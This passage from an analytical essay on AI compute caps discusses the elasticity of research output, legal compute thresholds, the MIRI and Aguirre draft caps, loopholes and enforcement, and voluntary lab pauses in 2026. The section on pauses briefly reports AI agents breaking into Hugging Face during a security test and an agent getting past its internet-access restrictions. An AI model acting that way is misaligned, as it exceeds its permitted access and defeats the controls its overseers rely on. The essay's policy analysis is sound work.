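The elasticity could also change, in either direction. Agents that choose experiments better would learn more from each one and make compute less of a constraint, while agents that only write code faster would produce more ideas to test and leave more experiments waiting for compute. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its human researchers gives some support to the first possibility. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made the better research decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025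 models. However, choosing well between given options is only part of designing good experiments, and the company was assessing its own product.

Unlike human researchers, agents run on compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must therefore have been at most 1% at the start, and it may still be modest. But under a cap on total compute, running agents leaves less compute for experiments. The developer can choose a better balance between the two, but it can't add labour without limit, although the formula assumes it can when L grows and K stays fixed.

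*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models some of this by separating two kinds of improvement. More efficient AI does more research work per unit of compute, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which the paper describes as a possible bottleneck.

Nobody has measured whether agents have changed the elasticity. Two members of Cunningham's group wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck, in compute or data, overwhelming. Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments to settle the question. A laboratory could, for instance, give teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and AI labour and compare what they discover. This would be expensive but far more informative than another analysis of 27 yearly observations.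 A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Mild caps and severe ones

Most of these estimates describe small changes. The manufacturing studies compare firms with similar mixes of labour and capital. Whitfill and Wu's data come from laboratories whose compute was growing every year, so they show how developers use extra compute rather than how they cope with losing it. Both sets of estimates are reasonable starting points for a cap that cuts compute slightly for a year or two, but for a deep cut the same elasticities lead to very different predictions.

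| Elasticity | Basis | Labour needed if compute halves | Labour needed if compute falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.89 | The same, with different compute prices | 2.1 times | 24 times |
| 0.83 | Lower end of Davidson's range | 2.2 times | 81 times |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 2.7 times | no amount is enough |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

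The effect of a cap depends on how long it lasts as well as how deeply it cuts compute. The slowdown model is the only one here that covers many years, but it describes compute that keeps growing at a slower rate. Its equation for algorithms can also show what happens if a cap freezes compute for experiments at today's level. If algorithms have been improving threefold a year and β is 1, efficiency then rises by a constant amount each year instead of tripling. It reaches 2.1 times its starting level after one year, compared with 3 times if compute for experiments had kept growing. After three years it reaches 4.3 times instead of 27.

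By that estimate, a one-year freeze reduces a developer's efficiency by less than a third relative to what it would have reached, and a three-year freeze reduces it by more than four fifths. The growing loss depends on the assumption that only experiments produce better algorithms. If Davidson is right that researchers eventually reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, the loss in later years would be smaller. The interviews suggest the same for a scenario with 900 times the labour, but in that scenario compute keeps growing.

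No company could hire 24 or 81 times as many skilled researchers. Under a severe cap, only AI agents could supply that much labour, but a developer with a tenth of its former compute would have little available to run them.

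## What proposed compute caps would leave uncapped

As of December 2026, caps on domestic AI developers' compute seem to exist only in drafts, although some laws contain compute thresholds. The wording of these drafts and laws shows where work displaced by a cap could go.

### Thresholds in law

Laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many.

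| Rule | Operations | Duty above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | Have a safety plan and a means of shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |

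There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has stopped training just below one of these lines to avoid the duties. Economists would look for *bunching*, a pile-up of models just under the line. Suppose developers released twelve models that used between 0.8 and 1 × 10^25 operations, but only three between 1 and 1.2 × 10^25. That sharp drop at the legal line would suggest that some developers had cut training short to avoid the duties.

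The test would be hard to run because few developers train models near the line and many do not publish their compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that authorities rely on developers' own figures and cannot check them independently. The leading companies have little reason to stay below 10^25, since doing so would mean giving up several years of growth in their training runs. Any bunching is more likely among smaller developers.

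How easily a developer can stay below a compute threshold depends on which compute the law counts. Published compute estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate training data, so moving work from pretraining to those stages would not help a developer stay below the threshold, but moving it to inference could. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none bases a duty on inference compute.

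Thresholds also go out of date in two ways. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Algorithmic progress also makes the models below the threshold more capable. A government may reasonably raise a threshold that only triggers paperwork, but it would have to lower one that serves as a cap to prevent dangerous capabilities.

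### Two drafts of a real cap

Proposed international limits on training compute have ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The range is wide partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training compute. *Taking control* (2023) made an early proposal to ban models above 10^24 operations, regulate those in a band below that, and leave smaller models unrestricted.

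Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give one of the most detailed proposals for compute caps. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, or AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and check that it used only methods on an approved list. Developers could give an existing model at most 10^23 operations of further training.

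The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. A cluster that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore take impractically long to break the ban.

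Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 operations, more than any model had used when he wrote, and running speed at 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s by his conversion. The United States would first ask companies that are based there, do business there or use American chips to stop larger runs. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips.

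Aguirre counts more of the compute behind each model than the MIRI draft does. He adds up data preparation, training, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model whose answers the new one learned from. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations training a small model on the answers of a large one that took 9.5 × 10^26. The small model's total is 1.05 × 10^27, which exceeds the limit of 10^27, although its own training used only a tenth of that limit. The MIRI draft counts only operations that adjust a model's weights, so the small model's total would exclude the large model's training and the compute that produced the answers.

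| Activity | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Ban above 10^24, approval above 10^22 | Ban above 10^27, reporting above 10^25 |
| Training an existing model further | Ban above 10^23 | Counts towards the 10^27 |
| Running a model | Free for existing models | Up to 10^20 operations a second per system |
| Research on algorithms | Ban on work that advances general AI | Free |
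| Small clusters | Free up to 16 H100s | No regular permission needed below 10^18 operations a second |
| Developers in non-member countries | No chip sales, but they can rent monitored chips | Export controls on advanced chips |

### What developers could still do

The largest gap in the MIRI draft is that it deliberately leaves people free to run existing models. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone could download many of these, so a ban on running them would have been unenforceable. In August 2025 the drafters also judged that existing models could do little to speed up dangerous research, but AI agents have since taken over more of the work in leading laboratories. A developer can also recover some lost capability by letting a weaker model run for longer on each problem.

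Aguirre does limit inference, but his limit applies to the computation behind one series of outputs. A company that ran a thousand unconnected copies of a model for different customers would seem to have a thousand separate allowances. His count also excludes trial models that researchers discard. Since leading laboratories use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, most of their research could fall outside the cap.

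The MIRI draft prohibits algorithm research directly, because a limit on training would not stop it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop past improvements. If the trends it finds continue, the median improvement that needs significant compute will take about 10^24 operations to develop in 2028. About half of such improvements would need less than the MIRI limit, even if the limit applied to all the experiments behind an improvement instead of to each run. Because compute needs vary widely, halving or doubling the limit would change that share only a little.

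Risk shifting could occur under either limit. Aguirre expects that a developer with a fixed compute budget might spend half on a general model and half on making that model superhuman at a narrow range of tasks. He welcomes this because he thinks narrow tools are easier to control. That is plausible for a tool that designs medicines, but less so for one that finds weaknesses in computer systems. A developer that built the second tool would have made something more dangerous while staying under the cap.

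### How training limits lose force

Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could lose the ability to enforce a cap if they wait too long. He explains that a training limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would occupy sixteen H100s for two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, an equally capable model will take about 10^23 operations (81 days on the same chips) two years from now and 4 × 10^22 (27 days) three years from now. Advances in training across many small sites would also weaken any limit on the size of a single cluster.

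A training limit also cannot contain a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. If a developer promised to delete a dangerous model, other countries could not confirm that every copy was gone. Governments would then have to monitor training and also the running of models on far smaller clusters.

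Barnett does not predict when any of this will make a cap unworkable. He argues that governments should act early, for example by tracking chips now, because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. Tracking chips is sensible even for a government that never wants a cap, because it costs little compared with searching for them later. His argument for urgency depends more on how fast algorithms would improve under a cap. A strict limit would probably slow that progress without stopping it, since roughly an estimated half of future improvements would fit under the MIRI limit.

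### Lower limits, wider monitoring and other rules

The simplest response to falling compute needs is to lower the limit. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do this immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree. If compute needs fell by two thirds a year, the ban's threshold would have to drop from 10^24 to about 10^22 within four years to prevent the same capabilities, which is the level at which the draft now starts to require approval. A limit that at first covered a few large companies would by then also cover universities and small firms.

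Lower limits are also harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and divided enforcement into three tasks: supervising known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They concluded that as limits fell, the first two would cost more but could still work, while finding hidden chips would eventually become impractical. They considered only technical feasibility, so legal disputes or a refusal to admit inspectors could hinder enforcement sooner.

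Rules on research would address the cause of falling compute needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. But unlike a limit on chips, a ban on research would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and would require officials to decide which improvements count as general AI and which belong to a narrower system such as a self-driving car. A ban would also be less effective if AI agents could carry out the research themselves.

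Governments could also regulate how people use finished models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen of them. These work reasonably well when the company running the model cooperates, but Ansari rated none adequate against a state that runs a model itself and wants to evade the rules. Aguirre would add strict legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Liability gives a developer a reason to avoid such systems even when they fit under the compute cap, but it has less effect on one that expects to be beyond the courts' reach.

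### Chips compared with loans

A compute cap has a large advantage over a margin rule because new AI chips are easier to track than loans. No regulator could track every dollar that might become a loan. Anyone with spare cash can lend to an investor, which is partly why US regulators took decades to extend their rules from brokers to other lenders. A government coalition could track new advanced AI chips because they come from a handful of factories. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

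Large data centres are also hard to overlook, because they need land, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips belong to identifiable companies. But hundreds of thousands to millions of the remaining chips have no known owner, and knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is.

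A compute cap holds up less well over time than a leverage cap. A 2:1 leverage limit will mean the same thing in ten years, but a limit of 10^24 operations permits a more capable model each year. An investor needs her loan for as long as she holds the shares, so a lender or regulator can still force her to reduce her position. A developer needs training compute only until the model is finished, and seizing the chips after that would not remove a model that others have copied.

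Copying also makes the offset share a less useful guide. Suppose a cap stops 99 dangerous training runs and one goes ahead somewhere else. The offset share is 1%, which would be a very good result for a margin rule. But if that one run produces a model that anybody can copy, the world may face nearly the same danger as if all 100 had gone ahead. In the formula that compares harm before and after a cap, k would be close to 100. This applies to catastrophic capabilities that need to appear only once, though even then the cap could delay them. For harms that grow with the number of developers or the amount of use, the same cap would still remove most of the harm.

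### Would rivals take up the work?

Scher and colleagues expect reallocation if a cap covers too few countries. They estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with today's leading models in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rule elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are based on followers keeping their current pace, but followers might slow down without a leader to copy, or speed up if they acquired chips and researchers that the leaders no longer used.

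Several voluntary pauses in 2026 might seem to offer a test. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused most training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. It said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards but gave no date.

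Other companies did not stop. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause. Google cannot have built it in response, because developers plan and train such models over many months. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, which shows that a company can pause some training without interrupting its releases.

Rivals can't do much in a few weeks. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took nearly two months, and a company that wanted to expand would also need to find chips, power and staff. A competitor's two-week pause would not justify those investments. Customers can switch more quickly, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing products during the pauses, so most customers had little reason to leave.

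Even a longer pause would be hard to interpret without knowing what the company did with the chips it freed up. If OpenAI used them for experiments or to serve customers, its total compute use may have barely fallen. The incidents behind the pauses could also have made rivals more cautious, which would hide any extra work they took on. A better test would need a pause of a year or more and records of compute use, hiring and customers at the paused company and its competitors.
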